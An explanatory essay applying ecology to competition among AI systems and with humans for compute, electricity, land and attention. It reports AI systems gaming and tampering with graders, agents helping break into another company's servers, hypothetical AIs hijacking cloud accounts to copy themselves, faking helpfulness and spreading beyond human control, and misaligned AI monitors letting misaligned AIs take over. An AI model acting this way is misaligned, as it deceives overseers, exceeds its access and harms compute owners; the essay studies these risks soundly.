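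Human authors also wrote the rivalry into these programs. Pacha Group's software removed other miners because its operators wanted the money, and if the two groups had merged, their next versions could have stopped removing each other. Worms copy themselves, but the copies are usually almost identical, and most improvements come from authors releasing new versions. These cases show that people who compete for compute will write software that attacks their rivals' software, but not that programs would develop such behaviour on their own.

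### Language models that reproduce

Hintze compared several ways in which a language model could reproduce. The simplest is to copy the file containing its weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Other researchers had already shown that an AI agent with access to its files can do this and start a new instance of itself. Because the copies are exact, there is no variation for selection to act on, and the lineage does not evolve.

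To produce variation, Hintze used models small enough to train from scratch in every generation. They had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, whereas the smallest commonly used language models have hundreds of millions. Each model carried a short program as its genome. Running the program trained a new model to reproduce the program's text. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the new model sometimes miscopied the program, and these errors were the mutations. In the first lineage, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because almost any change broke the code. Hintze then added text to the genome that the program never ran. A harmless spelling error appeared in that text, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

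He next put 100 models under selection. Each received the same amount of computation and used part of it for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. He then drew 100 of all the offspring at random to form the next generation. Only about 5.5 per cent of the founding model's offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, the figure was 92 per cent. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and all 88 models in the last generation that could still reproduce had inherited both.

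This is a small-scale case of one lineage displacing the others. Each model had a fixed amount of computation, so the models competed for places in the next generation instead. A model could sometimes win those places without being good at anything else. In an earlier trial, Hintze had chosen parents according to how little computation they used to reproduce. One mutant hardly trained its offspring. It used so little computation that it filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the whole population died out in the next generation.

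Tiny models could also adapt to a task. Hintze gave one lineage a game in which it had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and he restricted most of the variation to the part of the genome that played the game. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps of selection. He then tried passing on the weights directly, with small random changes, in 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The models that could still reproduce improved from 50 per cent correct to between 57 and 60 per cent on average and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Twelve others survived by disabling the line of code that produced mutations, so they copied themselves exactly and could no longer evolve.

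For a real model, Hintze chose Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available, with 0.6 billion parameters. It could not pass on its knowledge as a short program, so it generated text to train a blank model as its offspring. After two billion tokens (words and fragments of words), the offspring reproduced the genome almost perfectly, but on benchmark tests it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing. Producing it took three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a population of 100 better-trained offspring would take about four and a half years on the same card, and he expects each generation to lose more of the original knowledge.

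Larger models don't solve the problem, because they take far more compute to teach. The smallest model that wrote a working self-reproducing program had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze describes an untested route in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further on data that it also passes down and varies. This would take little compute compared with teaching from scratch, and each generation would inherit what the last one had learned. The manuscript awaits publication, and several of its results come from a single lineage or population, but Hintze measured the compute used in copying by teaching rather than guessing it.

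His results show that capable models are a long way from evolving on their own, but competitive exclusion can happen without evolution. If two models copy their weights exactly and one is better at obtaining compute, that difference persists from one generation to the next, as the difference in interest rates does between Hardin's two depositors. If each model's copies multiply in proportion to the compute it obtains, the better one will displace the other in a shared niche. Exact copying makes this more certain, because it prevents the losing lineage from adapting or moving to another niche.

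### How far AI systems meet the conditions

The first condition largely holds, because compute limits how many copies of a model can run. The second holds only indirectly. A model that attracts customers earns money, which its developer can use to rent more chips and run more copies. A successful model can therefore multiply, as a well-fed Paramecium does, but every step depends on choices by customers and managers. A company can keep an unprofitable model running or withdraw a profitable one. Inheritance is also loose. A new model usually takes much of its training recipe from its predecessor, but developers also borrow techniques from one another. AI model families are therefore more like breweries than like the programs in Avida.

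An AI that obtained compute for itself and used it to run more copies would meet both conditions directly. Hintze thinks it would be easy to detect a current model spreading covertly because such models are so large, but that better hardware and algorithms may change this. If several AIs spread this way, the number that survived would depend partly on how many different ways there were to obtain compute.

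*Godlike Causal Eventuality*, the self-published preprint in which one simulated agent always ended up in control, reaches a stronger conclusion. Its author writes in a blog post about the work that the universe ends up with a single god, "whichever one crossed a critical capability threshold first". The author acknowledges that the parts of the theory come from other people. It combines Lotka–Volterra competition with Eliezer Yudkowsky's equation for an intelligence explosion, in which more capable systems improve themselves faster, and with Steve Omohundro's argument that acquiring resources is an instrumental goal.

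Competition over one resource is enough to favour a single winner, and accelerating improvement makes it harder for the others to catch up. But the simulations cannot show that real AI systems would grow and compete by these rules. The author treats agents that live on separate resources as an exception, yet such specialists appeared in brewing and in Avida. A single winner is still plausible. One lineage did take over Hintze's population, and if one kind of AI could do every paid task better and more cheaply than its rivals, there might be no separate resources left for specialists.

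The preprint also treats the winner as one agent, but competitive exclusion does not guarantee that. In Gause's tubes, the winning species, P. aurelia, was a population of many cells that all ate the same bacteria. The lineage that won in Hintze's experiment ended with 88 members competing for places in the next generation. Even if one AI lineage took all the compute, its copies could still compete with one another for it.

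## Which resources do AIs compete for with one another, and which with humans?

The premise that humans and AIs depend on different things has to be tested separately for each resource, because two parties can overlap completely on one and hardly at all on another. Overlap does harm only if the resource is what economists call rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for the others. A loaf of bread is rival because it can be eaten only once, but a recipe for bread is not. How quickly supply can grow also matters, since sharing does no harm while there is enough for everyone, as with the air that lions and antelopes breathe.

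| Resource | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Overlap between AIs | Overlap between AIs and humans | How fast supply can grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Almost complete | Small, since people mostly need other chips | Fast at present, but new factories take years |
| Memory | Yes | Almost complete | Moderate, since phones and laptops need it too | Slowly, with a shortage until at least the end of 2027 |
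| Electricity | Yes | Complete | Large | Power stations in a few years, transmission lines more slowly |
| Land and water | Yes, though some cooling uses little water | Large around the same grid connections | Large wherever either is scarce | Land hardly at all, fresh water mainly by desalination |
| Data | No, unless somebody has exclusive access | Large, but mostly harmless | Small | Copies at once, new human writing slowly |
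| Money | Yes | Large where AIs sell the same service | Large where people sell the same work | Roughly with the economy |
| Human attention | Yes | Large | Large | Hardly faster than the population |

### Chips and memory

A chip has a fixed capacity, so whatever one AI uses is unavailable to the rest. AIs' demand for chips overlaps almost completely because they can run on one another's machines. "The antelope program runs only on the antelope machine," as Korecki and Carissimo (2026) write in *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, whereas a data centre can run any computation. Two AIs can therefore compete for the same chips even if their designs and purposes differ, while animals with very different bodies rarely compete for the same food.

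People need chips for phones, cars and washing machines, and these are mostly not the chips that AI runs on, but people and AIs do compete for factory capacity. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and the companies that make it also make memory for laptops and phones. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could better supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, wrote in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months and that it expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

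Even so, the supply of AI machinery is growing quickly. The capacity of the 93 large AI data centres that the IEA tracks by satellite rose tenfold in two years, reaching 17 gigawatts (GW) in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The sites should need about 50 GW when finished, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the same article, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, found the worst bottlenecks in memory, power equipment and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory.

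The scarcest input determines who loses when AI grows. While memory is short, extra electricity does not let anyone run more AI. AIs then compete mainly with one another, and with people buying laptops, which also need memory. If memory became plentiful and grid connections stayed scarce, AIs would compete with households, hospitals and factories for grid capacity.

### Electricity

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The world used 28,600 TWh that year, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centres took about 1.7 per cent, and AI ran in only some of them. In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand. By November it projected 1,000 TWh, with data centres built for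 AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* puts the additional demand from AI data centres at 350 TWh a year, more than Great Britain uses.

These shares are small, but competition can be much stronger where data centres cluster. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the grids could supply even at their peak, though the IEA does not expect them to build all of it.

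Electricity supply is growing, but grid connections are slower to build than power plants. Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, expects the world to add 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, about as long as some large data centres, and that transmission lines can take three to five times longer. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection. These include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so much of the queue is supply that cannot yet reach customers. The IEA estimates that better equipment and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 GW connect in the near term.

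Some developers plan to avoid the queue by building their own gas-fired power stations. By August 2026 they had plans for about 180 GW in the United States, TRT Haber reports, almost as much as the whole European Union has installed. Most of these stations may never run. The IEA checked American projects by satellite for its April report and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. It expected such plants to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. A private power station takes an AI off the shared grid, but the station's owner still competes with everyone else for gas and turbines.

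Residents near data centres often blame them for higher bills. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA's November analysis found no clear relationship so far between growth in data-centre capacity and rising electricity prices. A data centre can either lower or raise its neighbours' bills. For example, if a grid costs 100 million dollars a year to run and a million households share the bill equally, each pays 100 dollars. If a data centre then moves in, uses spare capacity and pays 20 million a year, each household's share falls to 80 dollars. But if the grid company must spend another 50 million a year on new lines and the data centre still pays only 20 million, each household's share rises to 130 dollars. When the grid has to expand, the effect on bills therefore depends on how regulators divide the cost.

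*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) projects that by about 2050 AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined. It assumes that AI used 1.5 per cent of electricity in 2024 and that its use grows by 15 per cent a year. The starting share is too high, because 1.5 per cent is the share of all data centres, not AI alone. The date also looks early. If other demand keeps growing at 2.9 per cent a year, the paper's figure for recent growth in electricity use, AI's use would match it nearer 2059.

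By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, total energy demand would reach the limit set by the sunlight that falls on the Earth in about 60 years if it grew by 15 per cent a year, and in about 310 years at 2.9 per cent. They take the growth rate as given, and the bottlenecks in memory and transmission are reasons to doubt that 15 per cent could last for decades. Still, the calculation is a reason not to treat today's 1.7 per cent as a lasting measure of how much AIs and humans overlap.

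### Land and water

For now, people and AIs compete for particular sites rather than for land in general. Data centres occupy little land themselves, though their power supply could occupy more. If solar farms produced all 1,000 TWh that data centres are projected to use in 2030, at a yearly average of about 10 watts per square metre, the farms would cover roughly 11,000 square kilometres, about the area of Qatar. The world has around 4,000 times as much farmland. Even if data centres used as much electricity as the whole world does today, the solar farms would cover an area about the size of Poland.

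Water is a more immediate problem in some places. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, which people nearby can then no longer use. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, modelled a cluster of 1,024 AI chips in the United Arab Emirates. With evaporative cooling, it would use 34.3 million litres of water a year, about as much as 190 residents use at the country's average of 500 litres a day. On the same assumptions, the much larger 5 GW campus that developers plan in the Emirates would use as much water as 400,000 residents. Immersion cooling, in which the machines sit in a bath of liquid, would reduce the modelled cluster's water use by 98 per cent.

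Desalination supplies 42 per cent of the Emirates' drinking water, so every additional litre used for cooling is likely to require more energy as well. Syed and colleagues also report that India's 271 data centres used about 150 billion litres of water in 2024, drawn from the same river basins that irrigate farms. In Bangladesh, housing, farming and flood defences already compete for land, and power rationing is common. Syed and colleagues describe their results as order-of-magnitude estimates because they used national and regional averages instead of site measurements.

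### Data, money and attention

Training a model on a text doesn't use the text up, so other developers can train on it too. In 2024 the discussion site Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google and, within a few months, to OpenAI. The same year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that, if trends continued, developers would have trained on the entire stock of public human text by some point between 2026 and 2032. This would limit each developer's progress, but one developer's use of the text would still leave just as much for the others. Developers compete for data only when access to it is exclusive. For example, a company can record how its customers use its AI, train on the records and keep them from everyone else.

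People do not lose a text when an AI learns from it. Its writer may still lose attention and income if readers put their questions to a chatbot instead.

Money is rival, and it buys most of the other things in the table, so parties with quite different needs still bid against one another. Capital spending by five technology companies exceeded 400 billion dollars in 2025, more than the world invests in producing oil and gas, and the IEA expected it to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. AIs that sell the same service compete for customers with one another and with people who do the same work. AI can also increase the amount of money available. If it makes a company more productive, the company may hire more people for the work that AI does not do.

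Human attention is the hardest resource to increase. A person has 24 hours a day, and the world's population grows by less than one per cent a year. Companies want people's attention because it brings subscriptions, advertising, and ratings they use to train their models. Two chatbots can compete for the same person's time, and both compete with that person's friends. Unlike the other resources, attention is supplied only by humans, so an AI that depended on it would lose it if humans disappeared.

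### What counts as one competitor?

A company can run thousands of copies, or instances, of one model at once. The amount of rivalry depends on whether we count each instance, the model's whole lineage or the company as a competitor.

Two instances of the same model need the same chips, memory and power. Whether they are rivals in any sense that matters to them depends on their goals, though they would be the strongest rivals if overlapping needs alone decided it. Suppose two copies both aim to prove a theorem and there is room to run only one. Neither loses anything if the other runs, because one of them proves the theorem either way. But if each copy aims to keep itself running, their identically worded goals conflict, because "itself" refers to a different instance in each.

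Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, defines competition between AIs by their different goals and assumes that the parts of a single AI share its interests, so betrayal never happens. The theorem provers would fit this assumption, but copies that each valued their own survival would not. Copies with identical weights may also work against each other if they receive opposite instructions, such as when one bargains for a buyer and another for the seller.

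Biologists have a theory about when copies cooperate. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene that makes its bearer help another at its own expense. His condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is one half for full siblings and 1 for clones. If a helper gives up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more, the rule is satisfied, because half of three is more than one. Between clones, any help that yields more than it costs will satisfy it. Exact copies of a model resemble clones, so we might expect them to cooperate and their lineage to compete as one unit.

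That expectation can fail when relatives compete with one another for room. Hamilton suggested that animals that stay close to their birthplace would evolve to help their neighbours, since the neighbours would usually be kin. In 1992 the mathematician Peter Taylor showed that in a simple model of such a population, the advantage disappears entirely. The neighbours who receive help are kin, but so are the neighbours whom their additional offspring crowd out. Biologists add this to the rule as a further term:

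rb − c − rₑd > 0

Here d is the number of offspring that others lose because of the extra crowding, and rₑ is the helper's relatedness to those who lose them.

Suppose a group of clones lives on a leaf that can feed exactly 100 young, and the leaf is full. One clone gives up one offspring so that another can have four more. The three extra young displace three young of other clones, so the sum is 4 − 1 − 3 = 0, and selection does not favour helping. If the displaced young belong to an unrelated family, their relatedness to the helper (rₑ) is 0 and the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, so selection favours helping.

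Studies of real organisms support this. In 2001 Stuart West and colleagues compared species of fig wasp in which wingless males fight over females inside a fig. The amount of fighting depended on how many chances to mate the males had, not on how closely related they were. In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, West and Angus Buckling let bacteria evolve in the laboratory and measured their production of a substance that collects iron for the whole group. Production was higher when the bacteria in a group were close relatives, but lower when they competed mainly within their group.

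The result suggests when a lineage of AIs might compete as a unit. If a company limits a model to 100 servers, copies that help one another multiply can only displace other copies of the same model, like clones on the full leaf. If the copies can acquire servers that would otherwise run a different model, helping one another makes the lineage larger. But Hamilton's rule describes what natural selection favours over generations, and Hintze's experiments suggest that capable language models are far from evolving on their own. For now, developers shape the models' goals through training and could train copies to cooperate or compete, whatever the rule would predict.

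Companies do not correspond neatly to lineages either. Competing companies can run copies of the same openly published model, and one company can run several unrelated models and move chips between them as demand changes. Companies own or rent the chips, so they are the ones that compete for compute today.

### Does limited compute protect human work?

People might share electricity and land with AIs and still earn a living if AI runs short of something people do not need. Noah Smith (2024), an economics blogger, argues this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people. But running AI takes compute, which will always be finite, so its owners will use it where it earns the most.

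In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce 1,000 dollars of value if the AI spends an hour seeing a patient, or 2,000 dollars if it spends the hour on electrical engineering. A human doctor produces 200 dollars of value in that hour. The AI is five times as productive a doctor, but it gives up 2,000 dollars of engineering whenever it spends an hour on medicine. They produce the most together, 2,200 dollars, when the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that she gives up less than the AI does by practising it. On this account, the different uses of AI compete with one another for compute, and people do the work for which compute is too valuable.

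Fortune (2026) reports a similar analysis by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, in which a person's skill is worth what the compute needed to replace it could have earned elsewhere. He finds that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, average wages are higher with artificial general intelligence than without it, though workers play a relatively smaller role in the economy.

Smith's example works only while there is more engineering worth 2,000 dollars to be done. If the AI finished all of it, the spare compute would go to medicine, and the human doctor would have to compete with an AI that is better at the job. Smith answers that a richer society always finds valuable new uses for AI, so the most valuable uses will keep drawing compute away from the others. Steve Newman, replying in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the principle relies on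 simplifying assumptions that break down in a world with strong AI. They disagree partly about whether demand for the most valuable work could run out, and nobody has observed an economy in which AI does everything better than people.

Smith makes an exception for resources that both AIs and humans need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because their owners could make better use of the city land and human labour that horses took up. Humans do not need compute, but they do need energy. If anyone could turn more energy into more compute, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or food. For example, if an AI earns 50 cents from a kilowatt-hour of electricity and a family can pay only 20, a supplier in an unregulated market will sell it to the AI's owner, even if the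 family needs it to heat their home.

Smith considers this unlikely. Making chips takes much more than energy, and he cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He also expects governments to limit or tax AI's energy use before people starve. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* about two years later, he added that the real economic danger was that AI might take so much land and energy that too little was left for people. He said the post could be read as a case for some kind of legal limit on data centres.

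Smith's exception covers some of the shortages that the IEA describes but not others. Shortages of memory and chip packaging limit AI without depriving people of much that they need, so they protect human work in the way Smith describes. But grid connections and gas turbines are also scarce, and homes and factories depend on them too. If manufacturers overcome the memory and packaging shortages before utilities overcome the others, AI's growth will increasingly depend on things that people also need.

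### When someone else wants the land

Korecki and Carissimo compare the data centre to an organism that competes with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with animals and humans for water and energy. They reject the idea that data centres and living things have separate niches, and cite cornfields in Virginia that have become sites for data centres. The data centre cannot reproduce without people, and people keep building more of it. Whether this makes it a parasite or a partner, they say, depends on how useful one finds its computations.

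Bardi expects the competition for land to be temporary. He compares AIs and humans to trees and grass on a mountain, where trees shade out the grass lower down but cannot grow above a certain height, where grass takes over. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people have traditionally lived, and worse in rainforests, cloudy coasts and the far north. By his estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. He thinks AIs would prefer space because sunlight there is constant and about seven times as strong as the average at the best sites on the ground. He puts the effective advantage of space at ten to fifteen times.

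The comparison with trees is limited because a tree cannot grow above the treeline, while a solar panel in a cloudy country still produces electricity, though less. Bardi concedes that someone could cover these regions with panels too. The boundary would therefore depend on how much power AIs wanted and whether space became cheaper than land before they wanted that much. He also notes that machines in space have trouble shedding heat and need protection from radiation, and that their builders would still need minerals. Today's data centres are not confined to deserts either, since about 80 per cent of their capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union, according to TRT Haber.

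Even Bardi's peaceful outcome would leave people worse off in some ways. He expects AIs to mine what humans have left in the ground, leaving people to live by recycling the remains of their own industry, with simpler technology and a smaller population.

Ecology gives a reason to worry about the period before any such separation. Humans have harmed other species mostly by taking over their habitats. In 2019 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services concluded that changes in land use had damaged nature on land and in fresh water more than any other cause since 1970. The most widespread of these changes was farming, and crops and livestock now take up more than a third of the world's land surface.

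The Xerces blue, a small butterfly, lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, where its caterpillars fed on wild plants related to peas. As the city grew, builders covered the dunes with houses, and nobody has seen the butterfly since the early 1940s. People in San Francisco did not eat those plants and had nothing against the butterfly. The two species' niches overlapped only in their use of land, and almost all the harm fell on the butterfly. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the coefficient for the butterfly's effect on people would be close to zero, while the one for people's effect on the butterfly would be very large.

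AIs could treat one another as their main rivals and humans as negligible ones, and still cover the land humans live on with solar farms. Similarly, builders can destroy a butterfly's habitat without considering the butterfly a competitor. An important difference is that people own their land and can pass laws about what others build on it.

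## What follows from the fact that humans hold the chips and the power?

People own the data centres and the land under them, so an AI that wants compute today has to get it from those people. Whether this protects people depends on who the owners are and how long AIs will need what they provide.

### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips, and chips it designed itself made up nearly four million of that figure. Epoch AI puts the five companies' share in early 2024 at 63 per cent.

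Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent. This estimate leaves out any chips smuggled past American export controls and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent when measured by the power the chips draw, which suggests that Chinese companies' chips do less computing per watt. Huawei is now the leading source of AI compute in China, but according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

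Some of the best-known AI developers own very few chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies Anthropic while its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, competes with Anthropic for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These middle estimates have wide margins of error and add up to about 6 million, roughly 30 per cent of the world total implied by Google's share. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

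Other parties also have some control over the machines. Outside investors or property developers own part of some of SpaceXAI's data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and companies may pledge data centres as security for loans. The electricity comes from utilities or from the companies' own power stations. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

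Epoch AI's categories of chip owners consist of companies and groups of customers, with no AI systems among them. An AI agent can start servers through a company's cloud account, but the company is the customer and can close the account. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, which would let an AI rent chips in its own name.

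### What the holders can do

People who control compute can allocate it, withhold it, repair it or switch it off. Different people often hold these powers over the chips that run a single model. At a company that rents chips from a cloud provider, managers decide how many chips run each model, the provider decides whether to renew the lease, and its technicians replace parts that fail.

An AI can get more compute by earning it, by persuading the people who hold it, or by taking it. If a bank tests two models on its customers' questions and pays for the better one, the winner's developer can afford to run more copies. An AI could also gain compute by recommending itself when a company asks it how to divide servers among several models. In both cases, one AI gains because people prefer it to another. The two AIs are rivals like two applicants for one job, and neither would gain by harming the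 employer.

An AI that broke into a cloud account and ran copies of itself there would not need anyone's favour, at least until the owner noticed. It would take compute from the owner and from whatever program was already running on the machine, as the criminals' mining software did.

Competing for human favour gives AIs a reason to be useful, but also a reason to seem more useful than they are, or to make their competitors look worse. How much people gain from the competition depends on how well they can judge which AIs are actually useful.

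### AI development as domestication

In 2025 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued that AI development has so far resembled domestication more than natural selection in the wild. They were replying to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition among AIs would favour selfish ones. Developers choose which models to copy, change and retire, and they can select for obedience and against aggression, much as people did when they bred dogs from wolves. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AIs while people do the selecting. They agree with Hendrycks that competition would favour selfishness among AIs that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision.

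Breeders can only select for a trait they can recognise. A farmer finds out fairly quickly which bull is dangerous, but a developer has to rely on tests that a model might pass for the wrong reasons. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, includes a model of this problem in which people restrict the copying of AIs they judge to be self-directed, meaning AIs that use all their resources to multiply. An AI can respond by actually helping people, by spending resources to look helpful, or by spending resources to spread through channels people do not control.

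In Lo and Zhao's example, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, looking helpful by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. People misjudge one AI in ten. If they cut the growth of AIs they judge to be self-directed by only 10 per cent, self-directed AIs still grow fastest. If they cut it by 30 per cent, AIs that really help grow fastest. If they cut it by 90 per cent, AIs that only look helpful grow fastest, because the few mistaken penalties on real helpers are so severe. AIs that really help grow fastest only when the cut is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

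Lo and Zhao cite an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The episode shows that agents can treat the grader as a target, but not that selection over successive models has favoured this behaviour.

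*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) derives a related condition. If AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, an AI that leaves people 20 per cent of its resources will lose ground to one that leaves them nothing, unless the one that leaves nothing can expect to lose at least 20 per cent through penalties. If monitors catch that AI half the time, confiscating 30 per cent of its resources is too little, because the expected loss is only 15 per cent, but confiscating 50 per cent is enough, because the expected loss is 25 per cent.

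Mohseni adds that if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, the expected penalty shrinks as misaligned AIs spread among them. If they catch four in five offenders when all the monitors are aligned, and take half of each offender's resources, an offender's expected loss is 40 per cent of its resources. Once half the population is misaligned, the expected loss is down to 20 per cent, and from there the misaligned AIs take over.

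### Repairing the AIs that helped

People can also influence AIs by choosing which ones to repair. Copies of a model share the same weights and often the same infrastructure, so a hidden flaw, a power cut or a shutdown order can stop all of them at once. Lo and Zhao argue that an AI lineage could therefore benefit from helping people even if it doesn't care about them.

The model runs in cycles of training and deployment. In each cycle, a failure hits the whole lineage with a small probability p. A helpful copy spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, so it leaves fewer copies in the next cycle. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, people's judgement is perfect, and if s is one half, they do no better than chance.

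Suppose self-directed copies increase by 50 per cent in a normal cycle and helpful ones by 35 per cent. After a failure, people restore every helpful copy and no others. Three lineages each start with 1,000 copies, and one failure occurs in 20 cycles. The entirely self-directed lineage dies out, and the entirely helpful one grows to about 299,000 copies. A lineage that keeps half its copies helpful loses the other half in the failure, but it grows faster than the entirely helpful one in the other 19 cycles and ends with about 418,000. Helping people protects a lineage against failures but slows its growth, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has some helpful copies and some self-directed ones.

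The share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest is

p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it exceeds one. Here h is the lineage's ability to repair itself as a fraction of the repair people provide. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed copies get without paying for it, either because people restore them by mistake or because the lineage repairs itself. If failures hit 5 per cent of cycles and helping costs 10 per cent of earnings, the formula gives these results:

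| Accuracy of human judgement | Self-repair, as a share of human repair | Helpful share of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 90% | None | 38% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% |
| 74% | None | 0 |
| 100% | 53% | 0 |

The last two rows give the limits. If people judge with less than about 74 per cent accuracy, selection favours no help, even from AIs that cannot repair themselves. Once AIs can do about 53 per cent as much repair as people do for them, selection favours no help even if people judge perfectly. The limits are stricter when failures are rarer. If failures hit only 2 per cent of cycles, selection favours help only if people are at least about 86 per cent accurate and AIs can do less than about 20 per cent as much repair as people do.

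People can also reward helpful AIs in normal times, for example with extra hardware. If the reward makes up for what the AIs lose by helping, selection favours AIs that help all the time. In this example, if the rewards are 90 per cent accurate, a reward of an eighth of a copy's normal earnings is enough. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of the rewards in place of relatedness.

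AIs that merely benefit from a prosperous humanity have no such incentive. If one lineage makes people richer and they spend the money on all lineages alike, that lineage helps fund its competitors' growth.

This argument assumes that copies of a model choose independently whether to help. If they all behaved alike in each cycle, a lineage could not protect itself with a mixture, and one pure behaviour would usually win. Selection is also slow. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens once human control ends, lineages typically needed 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to the favoured mixture. Developers can change a model's behaviour in a single round of training, so for now their choices probably matter far more than selection. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

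### When human help runs short

If people can do only a fixed amount of repair, running more AIs leaves less help for each. Suppose that with 100,000 copies running, people provide ten times as much repair per copy as the AIs provide for themselves. With the same failure rate and cost as before, and with people's judgement 90 per cent accurate, selection favours helpful behaviour 26 per cent of the time. At 200,000 copies, each gets half as much human repair, and the figure falls to 14 per cent. At 400,000 it is zero, even though people's judgement is no worse and the AIs are no better at repairing themselves.

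The number of AIs can keep rising in this way only if they can grow without human help. Otherwise, failures repeatedly cut their numbers, each remaining copy gets more human repair, and helpfulness can return. How thinly human repair is spread as numbers grow also depends on the type of repair. A technician who is replacing a broken chip cannot replace another one at the same time, but a software patch can fix every copy at once. Lo and Zhao assume limited repair when they calculate this dilution, but later in the paper they assume that each repair can be copied without limit.

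A lineage might also spend its earnings on backups and spare machines. In the example with 90 per cent accuracy, spending one per cent of earnings on helping people adds about 8 percentage points to a copy's chance of rescue, if people restore one copy for each they choose to help. Once the same money would bring back more copies if spent on backups and spare machines, selection favours lineages that stop helping people altogether. In the model, this switch is abrupt because both kinds of spending give the same protection.

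People may also stop judging carefully. Evaluating AIs takes effort, and if everyone benefits from the resulting good behaviour, each person does better by leaving the work to others. Lo and Zhao model this as competition between two inherited types of human, which is hard to take literally. In a more realistic version, a careful company would pay to test models while its competitors relied on the results.

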